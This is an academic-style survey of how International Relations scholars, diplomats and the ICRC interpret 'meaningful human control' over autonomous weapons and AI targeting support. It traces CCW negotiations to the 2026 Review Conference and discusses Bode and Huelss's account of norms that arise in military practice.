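# Meaningful human control of military AI in International Relations: competing interpretations and open research questions

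## The phrase and the systems it is applied to

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans exercise more than nominal control over the use of force. Campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase in the 2010s, in talks about weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Scholars of International Relations have since extended it to software that advises officers on whom or what to strike. Most of the disagreement is about what makes control "meaningful" and how to check that a system meets that standard. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has some control, but few people would consider it enough.

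Officials also speak of "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment". People use these expressions interchangeably, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026, although some concern a machine's technical capabilities and others concern what military policy allows it to do.

### Weapons that select their own targets

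An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the system, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. If they match, the system strikes. The person who activated it therefore probably does not know which particular object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

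A weapon does not need AI to fit the ICRC's definition. Landmines fit it, as do the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target. A drone that only steers itself does not fit, nor does a missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always while an operator watches and can intervene.

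The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe the operator's role in the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop supervises and can override. When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or stands ready to stop it. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

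The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) expressly defines autonomous weapons to include those with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises them, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update that directive within 90 days.

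The categories also reflect how operators are told to use a system as much as how it is built. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. That restraint comes partly from the drone's design and partly from its operating procedure, which is easier to change than the design.

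### Software that recommends

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform or recommend military decisions and leaves the decision to a human. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by what they do. Descriptive systems collect and organise data, for instance by picking out vehicles in drone footage. Predictive systems use patterns in past data to estimate what an adversary will do next or whether a person has links to an armed group. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. One product may do all three.

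Officers have used computers in such work for decades. An older program might use a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems use statistical patterns extracted from large datasets, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. An officer can redo a range calculation on paper, but there may be no short explanation of why a program flagged one house and not its neighbour.

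Nadibaidze and colleagues use the usual name for these systems but distrust the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human's role in the decision, which is an empirical question.

There can be little difference between such software and an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same type of software might control a weapon directly or advise a person on targeting. The difference is whether a person makes a decision between the software's output and the attack.

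### From objective to strike assessment

Where that decision stands depends on the targeting process, the sequence of steps by which armed forces choose and attack targets. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases. The American doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) has almost the same six, with the warning that they need not follow one another rigidly and that some steps may run at the same time. In simplified form:

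1. **Objectives.** The commander states what the operation should achieve and which kinds of target serve that purpose, within limits that political leaders set. Software may simulate how an adversary would respond, but the choice of aims is a human one.
2. **Target development.** Intelligence staff study how the adversary's forces work, look for candidate targets and build a file on each. Software can find patterns in satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications, and can nominate candidates. A board under the commander or a delegate, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then decides which candidates are valid targets. This is the first human approval.
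3. **Capabilities.** Staff match weapons to the validated targets and estimate collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. Software can model the effects of different weapons and times of attack, and rank the possible courses of action.
4. **Decision.** The commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which works as a formal order to attack them, and can refuse any strike on it. This is the second approval.
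5. **Execution.** Units plan the mission and carry it out. Those who strike must still call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An autonomous weapon does its own selecting at this point.
6. **Assessment.** Staff estimate what the strike did, civilian casualties included, and recommend a further attack or the removal of the target from the list. Software can help to sort the evidence. The results feed the next round.

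Soldiers call this slower process deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and leaves less time for the same judgements. NATO's procedures do not apply to close combat.

Several people therefore share in the approval, and most of them work from material that somebody else prepared. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. A commander in phase 4 chooses from a list largely settled in phase 2, so a pattern-finding program can shape a strike even if it has no link to a weapon and the commander never sees its screen. NATO holds that at least one such tool, the method for estimating collateral damage, should aid the commander's judgement and not replace it. It is difficult to see from outside a headquarters whether such a principle is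 followed.

### Rules of law and norms

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies throughout this process, and most of the debate concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) argues that precautions come before the weighing of proportionality and continue during it.

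Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" call for judgement, and the ICRC holds that humans have to make these judgements and answer for them. In one of its examples, soldiers have taken over a utility truck to reach the front, which makes it a military objective for as long as they use it, while a truck of the same shape nearby carries fleeing civilians. A target file that was accurate when an analyst completed it can therefore be out of date by the time a pilot opens it.

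Allies can disagree about what the law requires. Under NATO doctrine, a commander in doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes should presume that it is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation because it holds that customary international law contains no such presumption.

In International Relations, a norm is a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the phrase "standards of appropriateness". A legal rule has a recognised source, such as a treaty or customary law, and binds a state even if its officers do not think it sensible. A norm rests on what people expect of one another. Soldiers may follow it because that is how a competent force behaves, and a breach may bring disapproval without breaking any law.

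Laws and norms often coincide, but they can differ. NATO allows its targeting guidance to be stricter than the law but never looser, so the alliance can rule out lawful strikes. The restrained use of autonomous weapons against missiles and radars, away from civilians, is a less certain case. Humanitarian law does not specifically mention autonomous weapons, and the ICRC wants states to write much of this restraint into a treaty. Whether the restraint is already a norm depends on whether armed forces think they ought to behave this way or merely find it convenient for now, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases. Norms can also change without negotiation. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, study how testing, developing and using weapons changes what counts as acceptable control.

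### A human in the loop by definition

For years the international debate focused on weapons, which come at the end of the targeting process. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus hid uses of AI that may matter more. The debate has since widened to decision support, partly because reporters described software that helped armed forces find and choose targets in Gaza and Ukraine. Another reason is that the loop vocabulary, which distinguishes weapons by whether a person approves the attack, can't distinguish one decision support system from another. A system that only recommends has a human in the loop by definition, even if nobody has ever rejected its recommendations.

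Nadibaidze and colleagues write that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they report a worry that decision-makers may turn into "rubber stamps". Nadibaidze returned to this point in a 2025 *Q&A* with Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, saying that the human officially decides but may have trusted the system's output too much.

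Suppose an officer has to review 50 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 9 minutes and 36 seconds for each, with no break. If five of the files are difficult and take 40 minutes each, the other 45 get a little over six minutes each. In that time the officer has to read the file, check the date of the imagery, consider who else might be in the building, and decide.

These numbers are not enough to establish whether the officer has control. Six minutes may be plenty if a careful team has already checked every file and the officer can send doubtful ones back, but it may be close to worthless if the officer sees only a score and a map reference. The software might even improve matters. The ICRC, which worries about over-reliance, also told the United Nations in 2025 that such systems may help to reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. The outcome of the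 shift doesn't reveal much either, since an officer who approves all 50 targets may have received excellent recommendations or may have stopped reading them.

A lawyer would ask whether the officer made the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precaution require. Someone who studies organisations would ask who set the number at 50 and whether the officer faces consequences for refusing. Other questions are what the unit has come to regard as a normal review and how a tired person responds to the forty-third confident recommendation of the day. These questions need different evidence and can lead to different conclusions about the same shift. This leaves open whether meaningful human control is a legal standard, a property of an organisation, a habit formed in practice, or a psychological fact about operators.

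## Legal and diplomatic definitions, from 2013 to the 2026 Geneva conference

Governments and campaigners mostly treat meaningful human control as a legal standard or a draft of one. Their papers and speeches are good evidence of what a state was willing to say in public and which words it refused, but much weaker evidence of how its armed forces behave. Diplomats in Geneva do not inspect launch records, and a state may exercise more or less control in practice than it promises.

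### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons do to civilians, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this commitment meant little until the government explained what control involved, and it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It suggested that such control has three elements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a system has proposed a particular object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

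Without the word "individual", a general who approved a month of air strikes in a single order could claim to have controlled each strike.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tested the phrase against weapons that armed forces already had. A bomber crew in the Second World War knew far less about what its bombs would hit than the operator of a modern guided missile does. If hardly any weapon in history meets a standard, failing to meet it is not a problem specific to autonomous weapons. Their own version requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the attack is lawful. It also requires proper design, testing and training. It does not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch.

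Armed forces' past practice is a doubtful baseline, though, because it does not prove that their control over a weapon was good enough. States later outlawed the area bombing of cities, for example, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing for diplomats; Moyes was one of the heads of Article 36. They began from two premises that they expected most people to accept. One is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The other is that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not control in any substantial sense. They then listed what control needs:

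- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

They also warned that autonomy could broaden what legally counts as "an attack". If one launch covers a whole region for a week, a single legal judgement has to apply to everything the weapon strikes there.

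Within three years, the phrase "meaningful human control" had at least three sets of conditions. All require an informed human decision, but they differ on whether it can be made entirely before launch.

### Control that varies with the weapon and the task

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argued in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that the amount of human control required depends on the mission, the place and the weapon. In each case, it must be enough for the human to prevent a malfunction from causing a massacre, remain someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives.

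The model uses a five-step ladder that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had proposed:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement.

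If-then "bridge rules" would assign each kind of mission to a step. The most demanding steps apply by default, and a state may use a less demanding one only where states have agreed on an exception. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles is the natural candidate for step four, because it fires at objects and human approval would come too late.

This addresses Horowitz and Scharre's worry about standards that ordinary weapons fail. It also shifts the disagreement to the bridge rules, which states would have to negotiate one at a time. Steps two and three describe decision-support systems, so the ladder covers both halves of the debate, which few diplomatic texts do. But it classifies decisions only by who makes them, so an approval counts as step three whether the officer spent six minutes or six seconds on the file.

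### What governments have written

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, first issued in 2012, uses the term "judgment" where Article 36 used "control". It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American officials have explained that a person can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The directive's other requirements are firmer. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and a weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get new instructions.

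The update the White House ordered was due in September 2026, but the government had still not published it late that month, according to Tan Jingjing's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays Washington Post reporting.

Two other sets of documents, all nonbinding, cover military AI in general, including decision support. The US-sponsored Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), endorsed by more than fifty states, calls for "appropriate care" and for training that reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 with a call for safeguards and "human oversight", which acknowledged that people have limited time and capacity. Participants at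 the 2024 Seoul summit instead chose the phrase "appropriate human involvement". At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China did not.

The main negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. Its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, and informal expert meetings followed from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over, working by consensus, which in practice gives each state a veto.

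From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", revising the draft as states commented. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of these weapons without "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At one consultation the chair asked states whether humanitarian law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise control less directly, beforehand. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, sets out these questions. The experts of 2015 and 2016 had disagreed on the same questions.

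A smaller change affected which weapons the text would cover. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how delegates argued over the word "identify" in September 2025. The draft then covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. By December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) referred to systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a state could argue that a weapon falls outside it if separate software, or an analyst using that software, has identified the target.

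The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, along with measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

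On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through large cuts. Tan lists three of the deleted requirements: that systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review military targets identified by an AI system before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that the review requirement was cut. Both rely on the Washington Post, but Austria's complaint to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute supports their general account. The review requirement was also the part of the text that came closest to addressing the problem of decision support.

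### The wordings applied to one attack

Suppose a commander expects enemy armour on a twenty-kilometre stretch of road within the next two hours. The commander launches a loitering munition programmed to search that stretch and dive on the first object that matches its profile of an armoured vehicle. The commander knows that jamming will cut the link after launch and that nobody will be able to call the munition back. The latest images of the road are an hour old and show no civilians.

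None of the documents discusses this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their wording. The table includes the ICRC's treaty proposal. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for human supervision with the ability to intervene.

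| Standard | Likely verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Forbids | Before the strike, nobody knows which vehicle the munition has picked or why |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Could permit | Whether hour-old images are enough to judge that the attack is lawful |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably forbids | Nobody can intervene in time |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Forbids | Step five of the ladder, with no agreed exception |
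| US directive | Could permit | Senior approval of the weapon, and reliable limits of time and area |
| REAIM texts | No verdict | They do not specify who must oversee what, or when |
| ICRC proposal | Probably forbids | The vehicle is an acceptable target, but supervision ends at launch |
| CCW report of 2026 | Could permit | Judgement before launch may count as indirect control |

Most of the disagreement is about whether a decision made before launch can count as control over what happens an hour later. All the texts that could permit such an attack allow the earlier decision to count as control.

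The CCW report does at least settle whether this munition is an autonomous weapon. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch, the chair, put on record at the group's last session how members understood the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as one particular formation. Limiting a weapon to a category like "armoured vehicles", within which the system chooses, does not exempt it from the definition. The Pentagon uses nearly the same phrase for its semi-autonomous weapons, and without the chair's explanation a state could have described almost any target profile as a "group".

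If the link instead survives, the munition sends back a picture, and an officer approves the strike within five seconds, the CCW text probably no longer applies to that strike, because a human has intervened. The attack moves up to step three on Amoroso and Tamburrini's ladder. Roff and Moyes could still object, because approving a strike within five seconds may amount to no more than pressing the button on request.

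### China, Russia and the United States

Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, compared the three powers' statements at the CCW with the technologies those states were pursuing. They judged that the states' differences made agreement difficult in any forum that requires consensus.

China had sounded the most favourable to a ban, but it defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly. Its 2018 paper described weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be switched off, strike indiscriminately and learn beyond what their makers expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. Russia accepted that human control matters but denied that new law was necessary. The United States also opposed a treaty, preferring to spell out existing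 law in more detail and share good practice.

These positions have changed little. In the UN General Assembly, the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, after supporting a similar one in 2024. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances" and asked for more time, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. China briefly welcomed the report and supported the "continuous development of rules" by consensus, which commits it to very little.

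The American record shows how far such statements can mislead about policy. Tan notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble the safeguards that disappeared from the UN text. A government may impose a rule on its own forces but refuse to make it an obligation to other states, since it can rewrite a directive whenever it likes. American positions in Geneva are therefore unreliable evidence of the rules the United States sets for its own forces, and vice versa. Neither the negotiating record nor the directive establishes how American units use loitering munitions, so Bode and Huelss's claim that military practice sets the norm before negotiators do requires other evidence.

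### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the report incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the March 2026 session, the number was over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

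Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count of 98 states. The title of its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than the description by the legal news service Jurist, which has 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A state can be open to a treaty without promising to sign it. The earlier figures also measured something slightly different, readiness to negotiate on one particular text, so the three numbers are not strictly comparable.

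The conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and it put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording through the final night. This is the most detailed account available, though its author supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, meaning it was not yet agreed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Later drafts proposed an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption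 in favour of a protocol, then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

According to Jurist, the two objectors were the United States, which favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, also lists Israel among the states opposed to binding rules.

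The result can be read as progress. The experts' previous mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *CCW MSP 2025 CRP.1* (2025), was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. The new one is to elaborate the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, as reported in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Switzerland presided over the conference and had reason to present it as a success. In September, the Swiss delegation had said that the logical next step was negotiation and that its objective was a legally binding instrument.

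The ICRC (2026) judged the result against that objective and regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days before the conference ended, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", the campaigners' original phrase, which governments at the conference had largely replaced with other terms.

Some observers now want a process outside the CCW, where one state could not block the rest. Bode and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulation would probably depend on a group of states taking that route, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. But the 98 states may not all support leaving the CCW. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea and India also opposed splitting them up. A treaty without the major military powers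 could still stigmatize certain weapons, but it would not bind the states that make many of them.

### Whether vagueness helps

Diplomats often defend loose wording as necessary for agreement. States that could never accept one definition of control can accept a phrase, keep talking and define it later. Critics argue that a phrase every state can accept, whatever it is doing, does not rule out any conduct.

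The first argument is limited, but the events of September support it. After three years, the experts reached consensus once the requirements of predictability, reliability and human review had been removed. The statements accompanying the report support the second argument, since Turkey, Panama and Austria all joined the consensus but understood its wording differently. Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Austria found the level of ambition well below its expectations.

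Vague legal terms can still have content. The rule of proportionality sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm, but a commander who destroys an apartment block to kill one sentry has plainly broken it. Military manuals, legal advisers and some court judgments have built up examples over decades. "Control" and "human judgement" could acquire content in the same way if some body had the authority to interpret them, or if states published how they apply them. India and the United States both proposed exchanges about national practice, which might be a modest start. Russia's position that each state should decide for itself what form control takes is an obstacle, because a state that sets its own standard can hardly be found in breach of it.

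In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warned that a new, undefined standard might also displace older, stricter rules, letting a state claim it had done enough because a human was somehow involved. Crootof proposed treating existing humanitarian law as the minimum standard, whatever the phrase turns out to mean. The 2026 report ties control to compliance with that law, which offers some protection of this kind but also suits states that want the phrase to add nothing to existing law.

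The chair's note on "specific group of targets" suggests that consensus can sometimes produce precise wording. The group was exact about which weapons it was discussing but much less exact about what people must do when they use them, which is where a rule would restrict armed forces. So far, loose wording has kept all the major powers in the talks but has not produced a standard that could settle the case of the munition on the road.

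## The practice account: how designing and using weapons sets norms

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, scholars of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, look for the meaning of human control in how people design and use weapons rather than in diplomatic negotiations. In their account, engineers, instructors and crews have spent decades settling how much a person needs to do before a weapon fires, so the question already had a working answer when diplomats in Geneva took it up. If that is right, armed forces will soon interpret a vague phrase in a treaty to mean whatever they already do.

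### The model that the account revises

In International Relations, constructivism explains what states do partly by shared ideas about proper behaviour, while other schools look mainly to power and interest. Its best-known model of how norms arise, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998, has three stages. First, advocates try to persuade a critical mass of states to accept a new standard. Once they succeed, other states then join, some out of conviction and some to avoid looking like outlaws. Eventually, officials take the standard for granted and seldom consider breaking it. The standard usually enters a treaty at some point during this process.

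Landmines fit this model well. A campaign in the 1990s led to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, and many armies gave up a weapon they had used for half a century. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons are following much the same plan, with meaningful human control as the new standard.

Later constructivists, including Antje Wiener, found the sequence too neat because governments keep disputing what a norm means long after accepting it, and officials in different places apply it differently. But Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that both generations of scholars look for norms almost entirely in public argument. This focus misses the earlier history of landmines. Bode and Huelss (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, point out that armies had used mines widely since the Second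 World War, but public discussion of them began only in the 1970s. For some thirty years soldiers must have had their own ideas of when it was proper to lay a mine, and a model that begins with the campaigners starts too late to explain those ideas.

### Norms that arise in use

The 2018 article criticises constructivist scholars for favouring deliberation over practices, which are patterned actions in a social context, such as designing, testing, training with and firing a weapon. It also criticises them for concentrating on fundamental norms, such as human rights, and neglecting procedural norms, which are standards of what is efficient or suitable inside an organisation.

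Fundamental norms concern what is morally right, such as not killing civilians, while procedural norms concern what works and might require a crew to react within ten seconds without second-guessing its radar. Bode and Huelss place the two kinds in different settings. The public and the courts ask whether an attack was lawful and who is responsible for it, while an armed force also asks whether the crew obeyed orders, survived and defeated the enemy. The same conduct can therefore be judged acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in the other.

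Wiener had already ranked norms from the fundamental to the "standardised procedure". In that ranking, procedures are specific, provoke little ethical dispute and exist to carry out more fundamental norms. Bode and Huelss think procedures can also shape those norms. The duty to take feasible precautions is a possible example. It is hard to say what is feasible without some idea of what competent crews normally do, so a drill that allows one minute for checking a target helps to define the duty. Bode and Huelss suggest that the absence of ethical dispute may even make a procedure more powerful, because nobody outside the organisation examines it.

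Bode and Huelss explain how something useful comes to seem right with two terms from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. People who follow a "logic of consequences" choose what brings the best result, and people who follow a "logic of appropriateness" do what someone in their position is supposed to do. For example, a navy might install an automatic gun because a human gunner is too slow. Rival navies copy it to keep up, and instructors teach recruits to rely on it. After some years, a captain who insists on manual fire has to explain why, even though nobody decided that manual fire was wrong.

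The article lists other pressures towards autonomy besides speed. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, sensors collect more data than a person can absorb, and planners expect machines to cost less than soldiers in the long run. But there are also pressures against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control and dislike ceding it. The American military has cancelled several expensive autonomous programmes, and Bode and Huelss cite a 2007 study that found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". A procedural norm could therefore either protect human control or weaken it. Bode and Huelss expect the pressures towards autonomy to prevail, but their theory does not require this outcome.

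Their article outlines a research programme but does not test it. Its main illustration is the American drone campaign against suspected terrorists, which in their view made a new way of killing seem normal before legal rules adapted to it. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on "people and other targets deemed a threat to the US". The poll can't establish that the practice led voters to accept the strikes, since they may have approved of killing terrorists by any means that kept American soldiers safe.

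### From the average to the acceptable

Scholars usually suppose that legal norms, which prohibit, and ethical norms, which prescribe, shape what people normally do. In *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, Huelss (2019) describes how procedural norms instead develop out of what people normally do, defined statistically as the behaviour of the majority. Manuals record some of these ways of working, but Huelss writes that people more often establish them where there is no guidance, or in departure from it.

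One example is an accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The investigators cleared the crew because they had followed procedure, and armed forces kept the Patriot in service. Huelss concludes that a standard of acceptable human control had emerged, even though the people who upheld it could not rule out further deaths.

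This is better evidence of a norm than a count of automated weapons would be, because it records people judging someone's conduct. But they may have applied a much older norm, that soldiers who follow their drill are not to blame for the result. An investigator can clear a crew and still think the drill was terrible. To show that the amount of control was itself acceptable, a researcher would need to know what instructors taught the next class of Patriot operators.

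Huelss's other main example concerns software that helps to find targets. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency, applied machine learning to the records of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to search for unusual patterns. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda, based on travel and calls that were part of Zaidan's reporting. Nobody had defined suspicious behaviour in advance. Huelss argues that the agency had left this to an algorithm, so that a shifting statistical benchmark replaced a political decision. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that the decision to kill was not automated in such tests, but argue that the software changed the quality of human control over that decision.

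"Normal" refers to how most phone users move about in the SKYNET case and how most crews behave in the Patriot case. Neither average is a judgment about what is right. A statistical threshold becomes a norm in the sense relevant to this debate only if analysts start to treat a high score as sufficient reason to put someone on a list, and the Zaidan case does not establish whether they did.

Bode and Huelss go further in their 2024 article, writing that machines are becoming "de facto agents" that create and change norms. They qualify this claim heavily, and the qualification is more convincing than the claim: programmers choose the parameters and low-paid workers label the data, so much of what looks like the machine's agency is human work that has become invisible. Bode has since moved the emphasis to people in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025),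 written with Nadibaidze and colleagues.

### Two processes and how they meet

The fullest version of the theory comes from Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, which connects practices in armed forces with diplomacy in Geneva. Bode had presented the idea as a contrast between a verbal and a non-verbal process in an earlier lecture, announced in Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms?* (2021). Diplomats treat autonomous weapons as a future problem that needs a rule in advance, but weapons with autonomous features have been in service for decades, and people have designed them, trained others to use them and operated them at what Bode calls "sites unseen".

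Designers make choices that look technical but have moral content. One example in the 2024 article is the target profile. In a hypothetical trial, 100 tanks and 100 lorries drive past a sensor. With a narrow profile, the weapon recognises 70 of the tanks and mistakes 2 lorries for tanks. With a broad one, it recognises 95 tanks and mistakes 15 lorries. Somebody has to choose between the two, and armed forces want to miss as few real targets as possible, which favours the broad profile. An officer who launches the weapon ten years later inherits that choice and may not know that anyone made it. Bode told the European Research Council, which funded much of this research, that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use (*How AI is reshaping the rules of war*).

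Training adds expectations about the operator, such as how far to trust the display and how quickly to act. As crews use the system repeatedly, their way of using it becomes the usual one. Bode finds that people involved in this process have come to see a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force as appropriate and normal. CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a summary of the project for the European Commission, says that the resulting norm of human control has a "minimum quality".

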